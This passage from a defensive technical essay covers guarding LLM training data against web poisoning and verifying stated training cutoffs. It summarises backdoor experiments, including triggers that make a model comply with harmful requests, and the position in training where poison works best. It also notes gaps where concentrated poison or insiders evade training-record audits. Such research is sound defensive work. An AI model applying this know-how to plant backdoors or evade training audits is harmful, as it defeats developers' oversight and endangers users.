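A malicious software package has to act on someone's computer, for example by sending passwords to a server, and scanners can look for that behavior, but a planted web page does nothing until a model trains on it. People who read the page may not notice anything wrong, because the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary prose. If the owner shows the page only to crawlers, no person will read it.

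There is no obvious place to report tampered data in Common Crawl, which has no curators to withdraw it and doesn't edit its published files. On PyPI, by contrast, administrators can withdraw a bad package for everyone at once.

Cooldowns also rely on someone else taking the risk first. daniakash compares the wait to letting thousands of other developers walk through a door first, in case the floor is trapped. With training data, the only people who take the risk first are other AI developers. One of them would have to train on the same crawl, find the backdoor, trace it to particular pages and tell the others.

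Software flaws that cause no visible trouble may be a better guide than disruptive malware to how long poisoned data could go undetected. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that vulnerabilities in npm packages took a median of about 71 months after the first affected release to appear in public databases. This isn't a direct estimate for poisoned data, because most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes that nobody is trying to hide, but it shows how long such a flaw can remain in public view. The Polyfill.io incident is a closer comparison because it began with a domain takeover, and it lasted about four months.

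So a developer who holds web data can't count on the public to find the poison, and has to do most of the looking.

### Checks to run during the wait

A page is worth excluding if its domain has changed hands and its content has also changed. When Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M for this combination, all three domains they flagged were false alarms. Their search doesn't show how many real attacks the check would miss, because the dataset contained no known attacks.

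**Successive captures.** A developer can compare the held copy with captures from before and after it. Text that appears in one capture but not the next may be vandalism that the owner removed. But change alone is much too common to be a useful warning, as in LAION-400M, and Carlini and colleagues note that there is no realistic limit on how much a web page can legitimately change. It probably makes more sense to look for changes to a few risky details, such as installation commands, package names and download addresses. Nobody seems to have tested this on training data.

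Ordinary quality filters don't separate planted comments from genuine ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either. The simplest fix is to remove comment sections from held pages. Few crawled pages have them, so this removes little data. Question-and-answer sites need a different rule, because their content is users' posts.

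**Agreement among independent sources.** A developer could accept a new claim only if several unrelated sites make it. Carlini and colleagues suggest this for pairs of images and captions, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one, but they leave the details to future work. Independence is hard to judge. A program that counts domains would count the Pravda network's 150 or so websites as separate sources. The rule would also reject accurate news that has only one proper source, such as a software library's release notes.

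No published test appears to give the error rates of these checks on held web text. Trials of package scanners show what such a test could look like. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran a scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with two false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages. Reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, and most of the 31 false alarms were people's test uploads. Neither trial can show how many malicious packages the scanner missed, because nobody knows the true total in live data.

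False alarms matter much less in training data than in a package registry, because a developer can drop every flagged page without reviewing it. The first scanner raised about 74 false alarms, or 0.08% of the packages. At that rate, a crawl of 2.14 billion pages would produce about 1.7 million, far too many to review, but dropping them all would remove less than a thousandth of the crawl. A developer could even tolerate checks that wrongly reject one page in ten, unless the rejected pages were concentrated in a subject that the model needs.

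The important number is how much poison the checks miss, and a developer can measure this privately. The developer would insert harmless test documents, written as an attacker might write them, into a copy of the held data and count how many the checks miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of poison the developer thought of.

### A three-level policy

A developer can combine a fixed cutoff, a holding period and live search by sorting web data into three levels.

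| Level | What it contains | How the developer uses it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old verified data | Stored copies from before the fixed cutoff, with the best available proof of age | Most of pretraining | Poison from before the cutoff |
| Held and checked data | Captures at least six months old, from a limited list of sources, without comments, that passed every check | A small addition to pretraining | Poison that nobody noticed during the hold |
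| Recent data | Everything newer | Retrieval only | A malicious page that the model reads while answering |

The six-month delay is a judgement, and no experiment supports that exact number. It gives the developer about six monthly crawls to compare. It would have been longer than the Polyfill.io incident, but not long enough for the average malicious package in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*. A longer wait helps only if it gives somebody another chance to find tampering, so an extra three months with no further checks would mostly make the data older.

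Delaying new data is a moderate drawback for a company that trains often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has training data up to June. With a six-month hold, the newest web pages in that data would have been from December 2025.

Some information is too urgent to hold. Dependabot's three-day wait doesn't apply to security fixes, because delaying them would leave users exposed to known flaws. A developer could similarly exempt security warnings from the hold, but attackers would then have a good reason to disguise poisoned data as security warnings. It is safer to make the warnings available through retrieval at once and wait six months before training on them, as with all other data.

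Data from the third level can leak into training if the developer isn't careful. Suppose a chatbot reads a web page in November and quotes it in an answer, and the developer later fine-tunes a model on saved conversations, including that one. The page has then reached the training data without any hold. The developer should date each saved conversation by the newest page in it.

### Where in training to put the newer data

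The evidence suggests that developers gain little protection from choosing when in pretraining to use less trusted data, though order matters more in fine-tuning. This approach relies on poisoned data doing more damage at some points in training than at others.

Souly and colleagues tested this with their backdoor that switches a model's output to German. They took copies that the model's makers had published from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on up to ten batches made up entirely of poison. All three used the same learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch changes the model. The backdoor worked well after about four batches, however much clean text the model had already been trained on.

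Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor but also made it harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and a tester might try such a phrase by chance. Clean training soon corrected those mistakes, while much of the backdoor remained. Putting the newer data early in training would therefore give a backdoor more time to fade, but also more time to stop responding to phrases that only resemble its trigger.

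The same team put poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, at the end, or evenly throughout. The examples were meant to create a backdoor that would make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective |
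| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 examples or more | Ineffective |

Poison added late in training therefore isn't always stronger. Its effect depends on how fast the model is still learning and on how much clean training follows. The team also couldn't explain why 20 examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end.

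Clean fine-tuning after pretraining may not help either. Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first clean fine-tuning stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

The order of the data offers little protection in pretraining, so developers can choose it for convenience. A practical choice is to add the held data late in pretraining, as a separate block, and to save a copy of the model just before. If someone later finds poison in the block, the developer can return to the saved copy and repeat only the last part of training. If the same pages had been mixed in from the beginning, the developer would have to start again. Newer web text is best kept out of fine-tuning, where about 100 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed.

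### One page from capture to release

Suppose a developer has a fixed cutoff of 1 January 2022 and a six-month hold, and wants to add a library's current installation page to its training data. On 10 March 2026, an intruder breaks into the project's website and changes the installation command to fetch a malicious package. The project's staff notice and restore the page on 14 March, but don't announce the break-in until June.

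| Date | What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | A crawler captures the altered page | Stores the raw file, timestamps its hash, and sets 12 September as the earliest release date |
| 20 April | The next crawl captures the restored page | Compares the captures and flags the March copy, because its command differs from those in February and April |
| June | The project announces the break-in | Marks every capture from 10 to 14 March as bad |
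| 12 September | The March copy's hold ends | Rejects it and uses the February copy, whose hold ended in August |
| 1 October | Training reaches the block of newer data | Saves the model, then trains on the February copy |

The April copy is also clean, but it can't replace the March one yet because its own hold lasts until 20 October.

If the project had never announced anything, the comparison would still have caught the altered command, because it appeared in one capture and then vanished. A more patient intruder might leave it in place for the whole six months. All the captures from March onwards would then match, and the domain would still have its original owner. The February copy would show that the command had changed, but projects sometimes rename their packages. To tell tampering from a renaming, the developer would have to check an independent source, such as the package registry's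 entry for the library. If the intruder controlled that as well, the page would pass every check and go into training.

The hold also did not protect people whose chatbots read the live page between 10 and 14 March, and blocking the page in June would not have removed what they had already installed.

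## Checking that a model was trained within its stated cutoff

A developer who applies a cutoff knows which pages went into the model, but customers and regulators have only the developer's word unless they can test the model or inspect its training records. A test can detect knowledge from after the cutoff, but it can't prove that the training data included nothing newer. Records could prove that, as long as they are complete and nobody falsified them.

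### Measuring an effective cutoff

The effective cutoff is the date that a model's knowledge of a given source actually reaches when somebody tests it. Cheng and colleagues introduced the term in *Dated Data*, along with a way to measure it. Their method uses perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. A model that trained on the March 2020 version of a Wikipedia article should predict that version slightly better than the versions from 2017 or 2023. One article is too noisy to show this, so the team used thousands:

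1. They took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They ran the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and recorded the perplexity.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities from different models aren't comparable:

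   relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

5. They took the month with the lowest value as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

If the averages ran from 10 to 12, for example, a month with an average of 10.5 would have a relative perplexity of 0.25.

The method gave the right answer for three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a Wikipedia dump from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia pages from about that month. The results for newer models were more surprising. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's training data excluded every page on wikipedia.org, but the model's perplexity was still lowest on versions from around January 2020.

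To find out why, the team searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for passages that resembled the test articles, and matched each passage to the closest monthly version of the article. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data came from before 2023. New crawls contain old copies partly because other websites republish Wikipedia articles, and a crawler that visits such a site in 2023 may capture text from 2019. Programs that remove duplicates also miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old text can therefore appear many times, while articles in the official dump usually appear once.

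An early effective cutoff is not evidence that the trusted snapshot cutoff was early. RedPajama looked like a 2019 model although it was trained on data from 2023. The lowest point of the curve shows which versions dominate the training data, whereas a cutoff is a claim about the newest page in it. A developer who added a few thousand pages from 2025 to a corpus from 2021 would probably not move the curve at all.

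The test is easy to repeat. It gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles and across models of very different sizes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the team's public code to five more models. But the test requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Asking about recent news

Newer methods need only the model's answers. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713 after checking by hand that nobody could have answered them before the event. For example, they rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 and kept one about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024.

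That left about seven questions a week. The team graded each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the date or dates at which a model's average score suddenly changed. The table compares the results with the dates developers stated and, where available, the dates the models gave when asked. GPT-4o's answer comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in the quiz score |
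|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | Late October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model's own answer about its cutoff is clearly not very reliable. Developers' stated dates are more accurate, although GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended most of a year before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023 and to 0.05 at the end of 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have been trained mainly on data up to early 2023, then given a smaller, selective update. A similar pattern could also arise because people keep writing about an event for years, so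 there is less online text about recent events.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured where models' knowledge ends on one task, financial forecasting. The test gives a model a month and no other information, and asks 20 times how the market moved. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the model recalls an outcome in more than a tenth of its attempts. Across 15 models from seven companies, the measured cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the companies reported. Jia gave no date for three small models because their answers about earlier months were no better than guesses.

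A full audit, which includes several other tests, cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, so cost is no reason for a customer to skip it. One of those other tests gave a different result when the same model ran at a different numerical precision, so an auditor has to record exactly how the model was running. Otherwise, a later audit may produce different results for reasons unrelated to training.

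### Why a clean result isn't proof

If a model with web search turned off reliably answers questions about 2025 whose answers were unpredictable in 2022, its developer can't truthfully claim a 2022 cutoff for all of its training. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a system prompt, the hidden text an operator places before a conversation, can contain newer facts, and that a model's real knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff. The model's release date is the only firm upper limit on its training data, but an operator can still add later facts to the system prompt.

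DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows that a small gap between a model's stated and measured cutoffs can be ambiguous. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's public summary says that it collected some of the data no later than about May 2025, while an audit by Jia puts the effective cutoff at July 2025. A breach would also make the effective cutoff later than the stated one. But the quoted statement covers only "some of the data", and a two-month gap could easily come from how the audit defines the end of knowledge.

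Wrong answers do not show that a model's training data is clean. Developers train models to decline questions about events after a certain date, so a model may decline a question it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after its last drop. A model can also train on a page without retaining its contents.

The quiz tests knowledge of the news, which poisoned pages need not contain. Souly and colleagues' poison, for example, was mostly random tokens, and training on it wouldn't help a model answer questions about the news. An attacker's pages could all date from 2025 and not affect the results of any current-affairs test.

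### Testing for particular documents

An auditor who suspects particular pages can use membership inference to test whether they were in the training data. The usual tests look for documents that the model predicts suspiciously well, compared with similar documents that it certainly never saw. Using text written after the training data ended is the obvious way to get that comparison, but it causes problems.

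Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how badly this choice can mislead. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its "seen" passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its "unseen" passages from pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best published test picked out 43.2% of the seen passages. A program that only checked whether a passage mentioned a date in 2023 or later, without using a language model, picked out 52.3%. Another that looked at word choice picked out 94.7%.

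The published tests may therefore have detected the age of the text rather than whether the model had trained on it. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached the same conclusion about a leading test. Choosing documents from a narrower period helps but doesn't remove the problem. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag for a conference with a March deadline.

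This is particularly awkward for checking a cutoff, because the two groups of text an auditor wants to compare always differ in age. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that comparing documents from just before and just after a date works, at best, for sources that publish regularly and change little.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided the problem by running the training themselves. They repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Beforehand, they made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They had an almost perfect comparison because the Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained on the same data without the added documents.

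Even so, they could rarely identify a document that the model had seen once. With false alarms held to 1%, their main test caught 3.8% of such documents. Groups of documents were much easier to identify. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. After fine-tuning, 89% of the effect remained.

An auditor outside the company would do worse, because they would not have a twin of a commercial model. When Banaei and colleagues used the published model from before the midtraining stage as the comparison, they needed 87 pairs instead of 13. They also found that the model got better at predicting research papers they had not inserted, because it had trained on other papers from the same site. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a given paper. An auditor who looked only for improved predictions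 would have accused the developer of using papers that it had left out.

A collection test could still help check a specific suspicion, such as whether a developer with a 2022 cutoff had added a library's 2025 documentation. The auditor would need similar pages from 2025 that the developer couldn't have had, perhaps unpublished drafts from the library's maintainers. The test can't help find an unknown attacker's pages, because the auditor has to supply the documents. It has only been tried on a model with 1 billion parameters.

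### Leaks in models with historical cutoffs

Models limited to text from before 1914 or 1931 are a good test of whether a strict cutoff works in practice, because leaks are easy to recognise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. An earlier version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The released model, Talkie-1930, still retains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its makers had filtered the training data with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases.

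They name two ways that later text gets into such a collection. Some modern documents are catalogued under the wrong date, and some old books carry a modern introduction or footnotes. They also found that modern AI sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text when transcribing scanned pages.

*A Language Model from 1913* traces two leaks to their probable sources. The model could give the year Czechoslovakia became a republic (1918), and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The training data came mostly from Harvard Library's digitised books, and the filter used each item's main date in the catalogue. That date is the year of printing for a book, but it can be the year the series began for a serial. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882 and the *Journal of the House of Representatives* in 1789, so volumes printed decades after 1913 passed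 the filter.

A similar mistake can occur with web data. A developer who takes the date an archive first captured an address and applies it to every later copy will admit pages from 2026 under a date from 2015. Choosing the cutoff more carefully would not prevent this, because the stored date is that of the first capture rather than of the copy being admitted.

The same study also measured how often several historical models could say something correct about an event beyond what the question already contained.

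| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 (chat version) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| The 1913 model (fine-tuned on the larger set) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed the least knowledge of events after its cutoff, but its result is also the least informative, because it could hardly describe any events at all. A rough way to correct for this is to divide a model's score after the cutoff by its score before it, which gives about 1.7% for Talkie-1930 and 3% for the 1913 model. By that measure, the 1913 model leaked more, although its raw score after the cutoff was lower. These numbers rest on a handful of answers, some of which may be lucky guesses, so another set of questions could easily change the ranking.

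### From archive file to training batch

Records can support a much stronger claim than any quiz, because they can cover every document. The basic tool is a chain of hashes that links each piece of training text to the archive file it came from. No standard for this exists in the literature on cutoffs, but a workable version would look like this:

| Stage | What the developer records | What an auditor can check |
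|---|---|---|
| Archive file | Its hash and source | The hash matches the one that the archive published |
| Captured page | Its position in the file, capture time and hash | The capture time falls before the cutoff |
| Extracted text | Its hash and the version of the extraction program | Running the program again gives the same text |
| Filtered dataset | The hashes of all the documents kept, and the version of each filter | Every document kept leads back to an admissible capture |
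| Training batch | The hash of the tokens, in order, and the step at which the model used them | The tokens come from documents in the filtered dataset |

The developer should combine the list of documents into a single published hash before training starts. Otherwise it could write a convenient list afterwards.

A program should check the date and hash of every entry, because these checks take little compute and a random sample can miss rare violations. If 1% of the documents broke the rule, checking 299 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if 250 poisoned pages were hidden among a billion documents, the auditor would have to check about 12 million for the same chance. Sampling is better suited to rerunning the extraction and filtering, which takes more compute, because a fault there is likely to affect many documents at once.

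These records still leave a large gap because they show only which dataset the developer prepared. The developer could prepare a clean dataset and then train the model on something else.

### Proving that the records describe the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave the name "Proof-of-Training-Data" to the problem of how a developer can convince an outsider that certain data produced a certain set of model weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that decide the order of the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient order later. Another method works because a model briefly fits its most recent training data unusually well. A verifier with copies of the model saved during training can check whether each copy shows this unusually good fit to the data that the developer says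 it had just used.

That second check can confirm that the declared data was used, but it is poor at revealing additions, which are what a cutoff is meant to rule out. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show all the expected signs of the declared data and still have trained on undeclared poisoned data.

Their own system records every training step in a signed, append-only log. Each entry contains a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. If somebody changes the weights between two recorded steps, the fingerprints no longer match. To catch a developer who records one batch and trains on another, the system repeats a random selection of steps and compares the results.

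In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, repeating 1% of the training steps was enough to detect meaningful amounts of poison almost every time. The largest model took at most 19% longer to train and needed at most 11% more memory. That overhead is expensive but not absurd for a company that spends heavily on training.

The near-certain detection applies to poison spread evenly over the training run. Suppose that repeating a step is the only way to expose a false record, and that each step has a 1% chance of selection. The chance of catching a developer who falsified k steps is then:

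chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^k

This chance is about 92% for 250 falsified steps and about 4% for four. Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor with about four entirely poisoned batches, so concentrated poison is a realistic worry. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four falsified steps, the system would have to repeat more than half of the training run.

The system also depends on a protected program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a statement about data without revealing the data, offer stronger guarantees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer first commits to the dataset and the weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can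 then request the result of any calculation on the hidden data. To check a cutoff, an auditor might ask for the latest capture date in the dataset, and the developer could answer without revealing any pages.

Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical. One method they cite takes up to a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of the smallest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. For now, such proofs are more practical for the last, smaller stages of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for this kind of training that requires the trainer to commit to the data in advance.

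### Insiders who add data after the archive check

An employee with access to the training files can add a poisoned document after the developer has verified every archive file. Neither the cutoff nor a record that the same employee can edit prevents this.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers attackers, such as employees, foreign hackers or misaligned AI systems, who want to give an advanced model a secret loyalty to some person or group. It proposes that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, audit the trained model for hidden behaviour, and prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for another. The note's author suspects that leading companies currently do only the audit.

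Tracking works better against an insider than against a dishonest company. If the system that feeds the training run hashes each batch automatically, and the insider can't alter that system or its log, a poisoned batch produces a hash that isn't on the approved list. A program can check every batch this way without repeating any training. A dishonest company controls the logging system, so outsiders need the proofs that take more computation.

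Forethought also singles out data that a company generates partway through training. An insider with access to the half-trained model might be able to design harmless-looking text that pushes it in a chosen direction, so such data needs extra vetting. Model swapping also matters for cutoffs, because even flawless records of one model are useless if customers are using another. The developer should therefore record a hash of the final weights and check it against the version in use.

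### Newer content from the later stages of training

Most of this work concerns pretraining, but newer material is more likely to enter afterwards. Talkie-1930's makers, for example, avoided ordinary fine-tuning data and wrote exercises based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the model's answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the grading stage, an earlier version spoke in listicles. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of training inevitably makes the model less true to its period.

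A developer with a 2022 cutoff has the same problem if a 2026 model writes the fine-tuning examples, and the problem is harder to see because nothing in the text will look out of place. The record for each synthetic document should therefore name the model that wrote it and that model's cutoff. The strict approach is to count the document as no older than the newest data used to train that model. The 1913 model's makers instead had Claude Opus write instructions but built the answers from historical documents, with a limit on added words similar to Yan and colleagues' limit. This restricts what a modern model can add to the answers, though its assumptions could still show in the instructions.

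Reinforcement learning with web access is the hardest case. An agent that searches the live web during training reads pages captured that day, and those pages affect which actions earn a reward. The developer can't list this data in advance because nobody knows which pages the agent will open. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning for this reason. A developer could keep training within the cutoff by giving the agent a stored copy of the web from before that date. Otherwise, it could save every page the agent reads and disclose that this stage used data from after the cutoff.

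### What developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI state cutoffs for their current models, usually to the month. Other developers are less consistent. *Re-Search* found a stated date of January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4 but none for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026) reports that Alibaba publishes no cutoffs for its Qwen models and that Google published none for its first Gemini generation. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2, though DeepSeek has since given an approximate date for V4-Flash.

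The law now requires somewhat more disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has fields for the latest date on which the company collected data and the period in which its crawlers were active. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets. The description must include the collection period, whether collection is continuing, when the developer first used the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

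Both rules concern when a company collected its data, which may differ from when a trusted archive captured it. A company that downloads a live page in 2026 and one that obtains a 2021 archive file in 2026 could both report 2026. Neither rule requires hashes or an outside audit of the dates, so a truthful summary can still leave a security claim unverified.

Outside assessors have been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since late 2026. They would be well placed to check a cutoff if they could read the training records and choose their own samples. Neither company's arrangement has been shown to extend to training data, and no amount of access to the finished model would be enough.

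### Evidence that would justify trusting a stated cutoff

For a rough idea of how current a model is, a stated month and a news quiz are enough. A customer who relies on the cutoff for security should ask for more:

1. A statement of what the date means, including whether it refers to capture by an archive, which stages of training it covers, and every exception.
2. Hashes of the archive files, with the earliest outside proof of their age, or an admission that the dates rest on the archive's word.
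3. A list that links every pretraining document to a stored capture, with a hash of the whole list published before training began.
4. An outside auditor's report that a program checked every date and hash on the list, and that the auditor chose which extraction and filtering steps to repeat.
5. A log of training batches that no single employee can edit, and a hash that ties the final weights to the model in use.
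6. Some proof that the logged batches produced those weights. At the size of the largest commercial models, this may have to wait for better methods.
7. Separate dates for fine-tuning data, synthetic text and any web pages read during reinforcement learning, with the cutoffs of the models that wrote or graded the data.
8. Quiz results from an outsider, with search turned off, in which the model answers well about events before the cutoff and fails on unpredictable events after it.
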